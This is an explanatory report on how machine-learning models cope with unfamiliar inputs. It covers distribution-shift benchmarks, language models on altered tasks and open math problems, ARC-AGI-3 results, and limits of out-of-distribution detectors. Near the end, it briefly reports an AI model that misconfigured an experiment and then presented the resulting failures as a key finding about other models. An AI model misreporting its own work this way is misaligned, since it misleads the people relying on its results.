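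Most of this loss therefore reflects harder pictures, and novelty may explain little of it. The loss still shows how sensitive accuracy is to conditions, because careful researchers had tried to remove this difference in difficulty and failed.

### Real changes of place, time and people

*WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets in which conditions change as they might in practice. Seven appear below, with scores out of 100 for models trained in the ordinary way.

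| Task | What changes | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in photographs | Camera location | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding heads of wheat | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Year, scored on the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Identifying genetic treatments of cells | Experimental batch | 39.8 | 29.9 |
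| Completing program code | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Spotting toxic comments | From the average to the worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |

Some of these gaps could arise because the new conditions make the task harder, as with ImageNet. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to find where farmers plant more densely. To control for this in the wheat, satellite and cell tasks, the compilers trained comparison models on a mixture of old and new conditions and tested them only in the new ones. The gap for these tasks therefore comes from the lack of training data from the new conditions. The hospital, camera and code comparisons lack this control.

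The compilers also chose datasets with large losses and left out real shifts that had reduced accuracy only slightly. The table therefore shows how bad a natural shift can be, and a typical one is probably milder.

Special training methods mostly failed to close the gaps. *WILDS* tested three that use information about where each example came from. One of them, CORAL, which trains the model to represent all the training hospitals alike, lowered tumour-detection accuracy at the new hospital from 70.3% to 59.5%. The exception was toxic-comment detection, where a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised that group's score from 56% to 70%. That gain makes sense because the training data already included every group.

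### Accuracy on the line

The bound allows two models with equal accuracy before a shift to differ widely after it. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether such models do differ widely. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy after a shift against its accuracy before. They scaled both axes with the probit transform, which converts an accuracy to a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

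When each model's accuracy on the new data was plotted against its accuracy on the old data, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the re-collected ImageNet and 98.4% on the satellite images. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the old distribution, moved it along the line but not off it. The models still lost accuracy, but a developer could predict how much, and the best model before the shift was usually the best after it.

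*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reported that where accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a developer can estimate accuracy in new conditions from unlabelled data. The estimate works only if the line holds, which unlabelled data cannot guarantee, so the method is consistent with the impossibility theorems.

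Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Some tumour detectors all had 95% accuracy at the old hospitals, so testing there could not have distinguished them. At the new hospital, their accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

All these measurements are now old, and most of the models they tested are small by current standards. More recent work has focused on when the linear trend fails or reverses.

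### When better models do worse

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps prediction in the training data but stops holding elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on pictures of cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, which learns to identify the animal from the ground. This raises accuracy on similar pictures but lowers it on pictures of cows in the desert. If models often relied on spurious correlations, the more accurate ones should sometimes do worse after a shift. The straight lines seemed to show that this is rare.

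Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the benchmarks. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the strong correlation between accuracy before and after the shift disappears when these conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show that correlation, so they are probably poor tests of whether models rely on spurious features.

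Averages can also hide the problem within a benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between the models' accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86. The researchers then used an optimiser to search for a large subset with the lowest possible correlation, and found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which it was −0.60. On these images, models that were more accurate before the shift tended to be less accurate after it. They did better overall only because they were more accurate on the other 16,433.

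A search through so many images might find such a subset by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models not used in the search. The result held, even when those models had a different type of architecture. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. Choosing the images least similar to the training data did not reveal the reversal either. The harm seems to depend on whether a learned shortcut still works, and a shortcut can fail on images that look ordinary.

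The reversed subset was about a quarter of the test set for wildlife camera photographs, but only 6% for a test with sketches. On tumour slides, every model stayed above chance even on the reversed subset, so a negative correlation doesn't mean that the models fail. Salaudeen and colleagues called the line "often" an artefact of averaging in the preprint, but wrote only that it "can be" one in the published abstract, which fits this evidence better.

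Spurious features are one possible cause of the negative correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can also be enough to cause it. A model can use irrelevant details to memorise the wrong labels, which may reduce its accuracy only slightly until those details change.

Some of this lost accuracy can be recovered. Waterbirds is a test in which the background, land or water, usually matches the kind of bird. In Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), ordinary training gave 57.3% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. When Kumar applied a fixed disturbance to each training image, the model changed its answer far more often on the exceptions, such as a waterbird on land, because it had fitted those individually. Rebalancing the training towards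 these exceptions raised the worst accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when training used human-labelled groups.

More training data can also help, even if the shortcut remains in it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) describes a task in which a handwritten digit's colour helps predict the answer during training, but the relationship then changes. With 500 training examples, a model trained in the ordinary way was 69% accurate after the change, compared with 82% for a model given only grey digits. With 2,000 examples, the accuracies were 90% and 93%. Both repairs need training data in which the shortcut sometimes fails, so they would not help with a shortcut that always worked in training.

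Another kind of model, the generative classifier, may rely less on shortcuts. It learns what the inputs of each class look like and picks the class that makes a new input most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that these models were more accurate after the shift than their accuracy before it would usually predict, on a test with faces and on the toxic comments, and perhaps on the tumour slides. The developers tuned them without using any knowledge of the shift.

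*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that use unlabelled data to estimate a model's accuracy after conditions change. It finds that these methods fail when groups in the data carry strong spurious correlations. On groups without such correlations, the same kinds of methods ranked models fairly well.

### Robust models or familiar tests?

Models trained on web images do much better on older robustness tests. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match pictures with their captions, and researchers have trained copies on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. Such a collection may include so many sketches and paintings that a test on sketches no longer differs from the training data.

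Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP recognises sketches of ImageNet's categories mainly because it trained on similar images. CLIP recognised 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training data and 35% of those with nothing similar, but only 3.1% of the sketches had a near-duplicate. The researchers then removed every training image that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was, which came to 8.3 million of about 200 million images. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would reach about 14%. The very similar images therefore account for about 5 of CLIP's 36 points of advantage over such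 a model.

But this removal left many other sketches in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats could stay. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removes the whole style. The researchers trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, then trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs alone. This model did much worse on renditions, and they conclude that CLIP's earlier success came from having seen that style in training.

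The two results are consistent if web-scale training mainly helps a model combine things it has already seen. A model that has seen dogs in photographs and cats in sketches, for example, may recognise a sketch of a dog. This ability is useful because new combinations of familiar conditions are common, such as a snowy village at night for a self-driving car. It helps much less with a style that is absent from the training data. Recombination is a plausible but unproven explanation, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether it accounts for their result.

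Newer models that combine vision and language still have trouble with unusual versions of common objects. *OODBench* (2026) describes a skateboard shaped like a cake, which such models may misclassify or overlook. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models on their reversed subsets and found that the correlations were positive again, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, since the models may have been trained on these public datasets. When a training set covers much of the web, it is hard to find a natural image that was certainly not in it.

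### Weaker, but rarely defeated

One way to judge these losses is by how much of its advantage over guessing a model keeps. The best model on the re-collected ImageNet kept 87% of its original accuracy, where guessing would get 0.1%. The cell classifier, which chose among 1,139 treatments, kept about 75% of its accuracy. The tumour detector's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%, but guessing gets 50%, so it kept less than half of its advantage. On toxic comments, the worst group's score of 56 is barely better than the 50 expected from guessing.

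When conditions change naturally, a model's average accuracy usually falls, but the model retains some of what it learned. This does not support the claim that an arbitrary new input usually defeats a system. Near-total failures occur mostly in particular groups, or in particular models that seemed as good as other models before the change.

A partial loss of accuracy can still make a system unusable. The tumour detector's error rate rose from 6.8% to 29.7%, which is too high for any hospital to rely on. The code-completion model lost 7.5 points, but a programmer who sees a wrong suggestion can ignore it.

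## Do the largest current models fail on unfamiliar problems?

A language model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and it answers a question by predicting a reply one token at a time. If new inputs usually defeated predictors, language models should do badly on problems unlike those in their training text. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups of researchers found evidence that they do. Models have since solved problems that nobody had solved, though they remain weak at some ordinary research work.

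### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each, so that the method stayed the same but the answers changed. In ordinary base 10 arithmetic, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and a carry is worth nine, the sum is 63. Anyone who understands carrying can do both sums, but far more text exists about arithmetic in base 10. Other tasks used a version of the Python programming language that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords for a retuned guitar.

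GPT-4 and three other models of the time scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially lower than on the usual versions. To check whether a model had done badly only because it ignored the new rule, the researchers added simpler questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. They concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

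The altered rules were uncommon but not unheard of. Programmers use base 16 every day, guitarists retune their strings, and Wu and colleagues say they did not try to find conditions absent from the training text. The experiment therefore tests rare inputs more than ones absent from training. People who learned to add in base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a lower score alone doesn't show whether a model is reciting or is reasoning with little practice.

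*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) attributes such weaknesses to training models to predict the next word of mostly ordinary text. One of the paper's tasks is rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Models make errors on this task, but the paper calls it "remarkable" that a system trained only to predict words can do it at all.

### Experiments with fully known training data

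Outsiders don't know what text a commercial model was trained on, so they can't tell how much a test differs from it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. "Rotate" is rot-13, so ABCD becomes NOPQ, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each exercise applied two operations in a row, and the model had to use chain-of-thought reasoning, which here meant writing out the intermediate string as well as the answer.

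| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% |
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 0.01% |
| rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% |
| rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 0% |

The second row shows the most damaging result, because the models had been trained on both operations and only the pairing was new. They wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but almost always gave a wrong answer. In another test, models trained to apply rotate and shift in one order had to apply them in the reverse order. They got every answer right, because the two operations give the same result in either order, but they got every intermediate string wrong. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues call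 chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution.

They support this with a theorem that bounds the expected test loss by the training loss, plus 2B times the distance between the training and test distributions, plus an allowance for sampling error. B is the largest possible loss, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. Once the distance passes one half, the bound exceeds B and is compatible with any result on new inputs, from perfect success to total failure.

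Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The trends were similar when they gave further training on the letter exercises to two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had already learned from ordinary text. This is fair evidence that a larger model does not make up for narrow training data, but much weaker evidence about broad data. Training on three pairings of two operations does little to make a model learn each pair as two separable steps, because memorising each pair as a unit fits the exercises just as well. Despite their wide exposure to language, the two larger models answered these exercises at random before the extra training, so they too learned the notation from a handful of pairings.

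The models quickly learned the unseen pairing in further training, even when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data.

### Problems that nobody had solved

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution cannot be in the training text, but a problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because someone found or checked the old solution.

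That explanation cannot account for the results of autumn 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. For 42% there is a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. The model proved that none have a real part above 7/8; nobody had previously been able to exclude zeros from any band of fixed width within the strip. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole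 hypothesis on 20 November, working with internal Claude models. djbinder adds that within a few months, AI systems or people with heavy help from them had solved dozens of open problems.

Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 new results, or 21%, and most of the rest are general proofs. The distinction matters because computers have long been able to find counterexamples by trying huge numbers of cases.

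The model still failed on more than 90% of the problems it received. That would be a poor result on a student's exam, but every mathematician who had tried these problems had also failed, so whether it counts as a defeat depends on the comparison. The problems the model did solve refute the claim that a model can solve only problems whose solutions it has seen. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls earlier AI contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof" in this sense.

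### Games without instructions

Mathematics has an enormous literature, and a critic could say that a new theorem is still close to it. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system copes when stored knowledge is of little use. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model by itself scored 37.6% on the second version, while a system that used a model to refine its answers repeatedly scored 54%.

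The third version replaced puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of handmade turn-based environments with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score accounts for the number of actions used, since a patient player could find a solution by trying everything.

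The leading models at first scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models often saw what an action had changed but failed to work out the general rule behind the change. They also mistook new environments for games they knew, an error that critics of learned predictors would expect.

Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games outside the public set when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With software that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The human figures came from about 500 members of the public.

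Astra did this by building a model of each game as it played. It kept notes in its own shorthand on the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the planned order of moves. When it could also run programs, it wrote tools for particular games. In a maze with guards and patrols, it started with a route finder, added the rules of combat, then modelled how the patrols moved. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. In this report's terms, it learned a world model during the test and planned with it.

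The format and some sample games had been public since March, so OpenAI may have trained its model on similar games. That would make the format familiar but not the particular rules. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, noting that the games are small, have fixed goals and are deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same effect).

Model size may not fully explain the jump from under 1% to 62.7% within a year. Successive commercial models also differ in their data and training methods, and their developers disclose little about either. The letter experiments suggest that size alone would not have been enough.

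### Where the models still do badly

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them as it would grade an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. All of this work needed correction before use, though Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could do it acceptably. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

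Epoch also tested more directly whether models could come up with something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe models trying to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, even though the models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. This early result is based on only one paper, so the figure could change a lot with a different one.

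Studies of scientific ideas have found similar limits. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that reason at length before answering explored a wider range of ideas than those that don't, but none spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect doesn't exist. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, so their ratings are a doubtful measure of originality, but the absence of null hypotheses doesn't depend on those ratings. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents reliably found errors when they ran the code, but had few new ideas.

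### What could explain the contrast?

One explanation is that the models succeed by combining known parts in new ways. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although Leech and colleagues note that it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. The explanation also fits the evidence from image models, which recognised sketches of objects they had probably seen only in photographs.

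Recombination can't be the whole explanation, because the letter models had both parts and still failed to combine them. Broad training presumably provides many more examples of how parts can fit together than three pairings do. The explanation also becomes empty if "part" can mean anything, since every proof combines known logical steps. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers. This may not contradict Sauer's description, because human mathematicians get many of their new ideas by applying an old technique where nobody expected it to work.

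Many attempts might also produce a rare success. If a model solves a problem with probability 1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one solution. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI says almost all its results came from a single agent and a single prompt. Leech and colleagues put the average effort at about three hours of computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. With that much computing, a model could try and abandon many approaches within one run, but thousands of agents could not work on each problem. The zeta result did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computing. In the ARC games, Astra took fewer actions than people did, so it cannot have won by trying moves at random.

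Extra attempts help only if there is a way to tell which one worked. In mathematics, a proof checker can be used for this, and in a game the model can see at once whether a move had the predicted effect. Models have no comparable way to check whether a research plan is interesting or a chart is too cluttered. This explains much of the contrast, but it doesn't fit well with the attempt to invent a training method, where the models could run experiments and measure the improvement yet still fell far short. Testing can rule out a bad idea, but the model has to come up with a good one first, and each trial of a training method takes far more resources than checking a line of a proof.

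The fourth explanation is that a model can learn from its prompt. Its parameters stay fixed during use, but each prediction depends on all the text in the prompt, including the model's own notes and the results of earlier actions. Astra's scores are unusually direct evidence of how much this matters. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% when it kept only its notes and 96.7% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. The parameters were the same in each pair of tests, so the difference came from what the model could carry over from earlier in the game. This kind of learning needs quick feedback and fixed rules, and the ARC games provide both.

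### Absent from the data, but within reach

A problem's absence from the training data predicts very little about whether a large language model can solve it, because almost everything is absent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those in any training set, so nearly every long question a person types is new, and models routinely answer such questions. Zhao and colleagues treat distance from the training data as deciding whether a model's reasoning works, which was nearly true for small models with narrow training.

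A model can handle an input missing from its training data when the regularities it has learned still hold there, as the quadratic braking formula did at 30 m/s. The rules of logic are the same for unproved theorems as for proved ones, so a model that has learned to apply them reliably can tell sound steps from unsound ones in a new proof and use that ability to guide its search. In an ARC game the rules are unfamiliar, but the methods for discovering them (changing one thing, observing the result and recording it) appear in any account of how to run an experiment. The model needs only these methods from its training data, because the prompt supplies the rest.

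Models also fail on things that are common in their training data. Hong and colleagues gave an AI model many examples of Epoch's clear graphics, but it produced a crowded one. They also describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. Output limits are a common problem in such work, and mistaking a flaw in the setup for a result is an old error in experimental science, so a warning system for unfamiliar inputs probably would not have flagged the task.

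## Can a system recognise that an input is unfamiliar?

Unfamiliar inputs would do less harm if a system could recognise them and pass the decision to a person. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags any input whose score is beyond a threshold. The developer usually has only familiar inputs to set the detector up with, since nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar ones will look like.

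Researchers mostly judge detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. Its AUROC is about 0.98 if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. If one image in 100 is unfamiliar, then 10,000 images produce 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

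### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a number z, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using the maximum softmax probability as a score, with low values suggesting that an input is misclassified or out-of-distribution (OOD). If a picture gets a logit of 3 for "car" and 1 for "truck", the score is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7) = 0.88. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of −7 and −9 also give 0.88, even though the picture may resemble neither class. According to the paper, the probability is misleading in isolation because wrong answers and OOD inputs often get high values too. The method therefore depends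 on familiar inputs getting higher ones.

Another family of detectors measures distance. The last layers of a neural network describe each image by a list of numbers called features. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far these features lie from the nearest class average, relative to how much they normally vary:

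score(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the feature list for input x, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. All classes share one Σ because there are usually too few examples to estimate one for each class (*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, 2022).

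Suppose a network has two features that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Cars average (2, 1) and trucks (8, 1). An image at (5, 1) differs from both averages by 3 in the first feature, so its score is 3²/4 = 2.25 for either class. An image at (2, 3) differs from the car average by only 2, but in the second feature, which hardly varies among familiar images. It scores 2²/0.25 = 16 for "car" and 6²/4 + 16 = 25 for "truck", and the lower score, 16, is the one used. If car features follow a bell curve, a threshold of 6 flags at most 5% of cars. This threshold flags the second image but not the first, even though the second is closer to a class average in ordinary distance.

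The third family uses a generative model, which learns the probability density p(x) of the training inputs. A detector can then flag any input with a low density, or likelihood. This seems the most principled of the three, since it needs no class labels and models the training distribution directly.

### House numbers that look more likely than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10, the small photographs of animals and vehicles described earlier. They trained a generative model on these, then gave it photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389.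 Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph.

The whole range of house-number likelihoods was higher, so a few odd images did not cause the reversal. Three different kinds of generative model showed it, and it also appeared when models trained on clothing were tested on handwritten digits. It was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

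A biased coin illustrates a possible explanation. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But so many sequences have about 600 heads that the result is practically always one of them rather than all heads. Mathematicians call these sequences the typical set. Similarly, an image can have a very high density under a model and still be nothing like what the model generates. The CIFAR-10 models, for example, never produced anything resembling a house number.

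In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Their test compares a batch's average −log p(x) with the average on the training data and flags the batch if the two differ by more than a set margin. This caught several difficult cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between kinds of generative model. The test also misses any unfamiliar batch whose average is close to the training average.

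One might blame imperfect models for all this and wait for better ones. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a perfect model would have the same problem, because density depends on how one describes the data. If an invertible function f changes the description of x, the new density is the old one divided by how much f stretches the space around x:

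p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|

With several variables, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′. Suppose cars pass a sensor at 10 to 20 m/s, and the density falls steadily from 0.15 per m/s at the slow end to 0.05 at the fast end, so the fastest cars have the lowest density. If the sensor instead records the time each car takes to cover 100 metres, which is 100/v seconds, the density is 0.15 per second for the slowest cars and 0.05 × 20²/100 = 0.20 for the fastest. The slowest cars now have the lower density, although both densities are exactly right for the same traffic.

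Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, one can always find a description in which every input has the same density. Under that description, neither low density nor the typicality test picks out any input. If we exclude such descriptions because nobody would use them for images, then detection depends partly on the choice of description, and Le Lan and Dinh ask for that choice to be justified.

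A detector should measure how much more probable an input is under some other source than under the training distribution. This ratio, p(x | OOD) / p(x), is the same however the input is described, but calculating it requires some idea of the other source. In an example from Li and colleagues, the familiar data come from a bell curve centred on 0 and the OOD data from one centred on 2. The correct density model treats −2 and +2 as equally unfamiliar and gets an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger numbers as more unfamiliar and gets 0.92. It does better because its centre happens to be misplaced in the direction away from the OOD data.

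### Scores that measure something else

Li and colleagues make a similar objection to the other two families. Softmax scores measure whether the classifier's choice of label is uncertain, and Mahalanobis scores measure whether the features it extracts from the input are unusual. Neither is the same as the input coming from another distribution.

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis score to detect dogs as unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Cats and dogs had overlapping features because the network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Where their features are the same, no threshold on the score can separate them.

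A classifier can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to give, even though the photographs are familiar. Confidence distinguished these from OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar photographs. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images on average across 14 models.

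The usual remedies help less than one might expect:

- A developer can add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- Training a model to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most tests with new classes. But it reduced the model's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
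- An ensemble of models can flag inputs on which its members disagree. As training data grows, the members come to agree everywhere, including on inputs unlike any of the data.
- Larger models trained on more data do detect more. Even the largest one tested, which had learned from internet-scale data, still had at least 5 points of AUROC missing because familiar and OOD images had indistinguishable features.

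More accurate classifiers aren't reliably better at detecting unfamiliar inputs either. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard version, and declined slightly on average above that. Several of the methods that raise accuracy also squeeze the network's features closer together, which would explain the decline. No detector was best for every network.

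Li and colleagues conclude that using such classifiers for detection is "fundamentally flawed". That seems right for anyone who wants to know whether an input came from a different distribution, but users often care more about whether the answer will be wrong. If a model correctly classifies photographs from a new hospital, it doesn't need to flag them. Detection still fails on the dogs by this standard, since every dog gets a wrong label and almost none gets a useful warning.

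### Red ink and black ink

Unfamiliar inputs can be harder to detect when they look less like the training data. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found such cases in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained classifiers to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using only photographs without ink marks, and then tested whether detectors flagged images with ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black looks less like the reddish lesions the classifiers had been trained on.

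The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting the passes of players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. In tests of 40 detectors, average AUROC fell by 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for confidence-based ones when the marks differed in colour from the lesions. Recolouring the marks in the same photographs had a similar effect, so other differences between the photographs cannot explain the drop. In a test with a classifier for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. This reversed after the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images.

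A possible reason is that the Mahalanobis formula divides each deviation by the normal variance in that direction, so a large change along a highly variable direction adds little to the distance. Anthony and colleagues found that changes in ink colour tended to lie along such directions. Removing the most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap, but a developer has to know first that colour is the problem. The missed marks also matter medically, since black ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 9 points and purple ink by 20.

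### What a benchmark score is worth

Despite these many failures, published detectors often reach an AUROC above 0.9, partly because developers fit some detectors to examples of the OOD data in the benchmark. They test on different images, which rules out memorising individual pictures, but these images often come from the same OOD dataset.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors to some OOD datasets and tested them on another that was not used in the fitting. Their baseline was a distance-based score that uses no OOD data. The figures below are AUROC in percent, so random guessing gives 50.

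| Detector | ImageNet, same OOD dataset | ImageNet, new OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, same OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, new OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to OOD data | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
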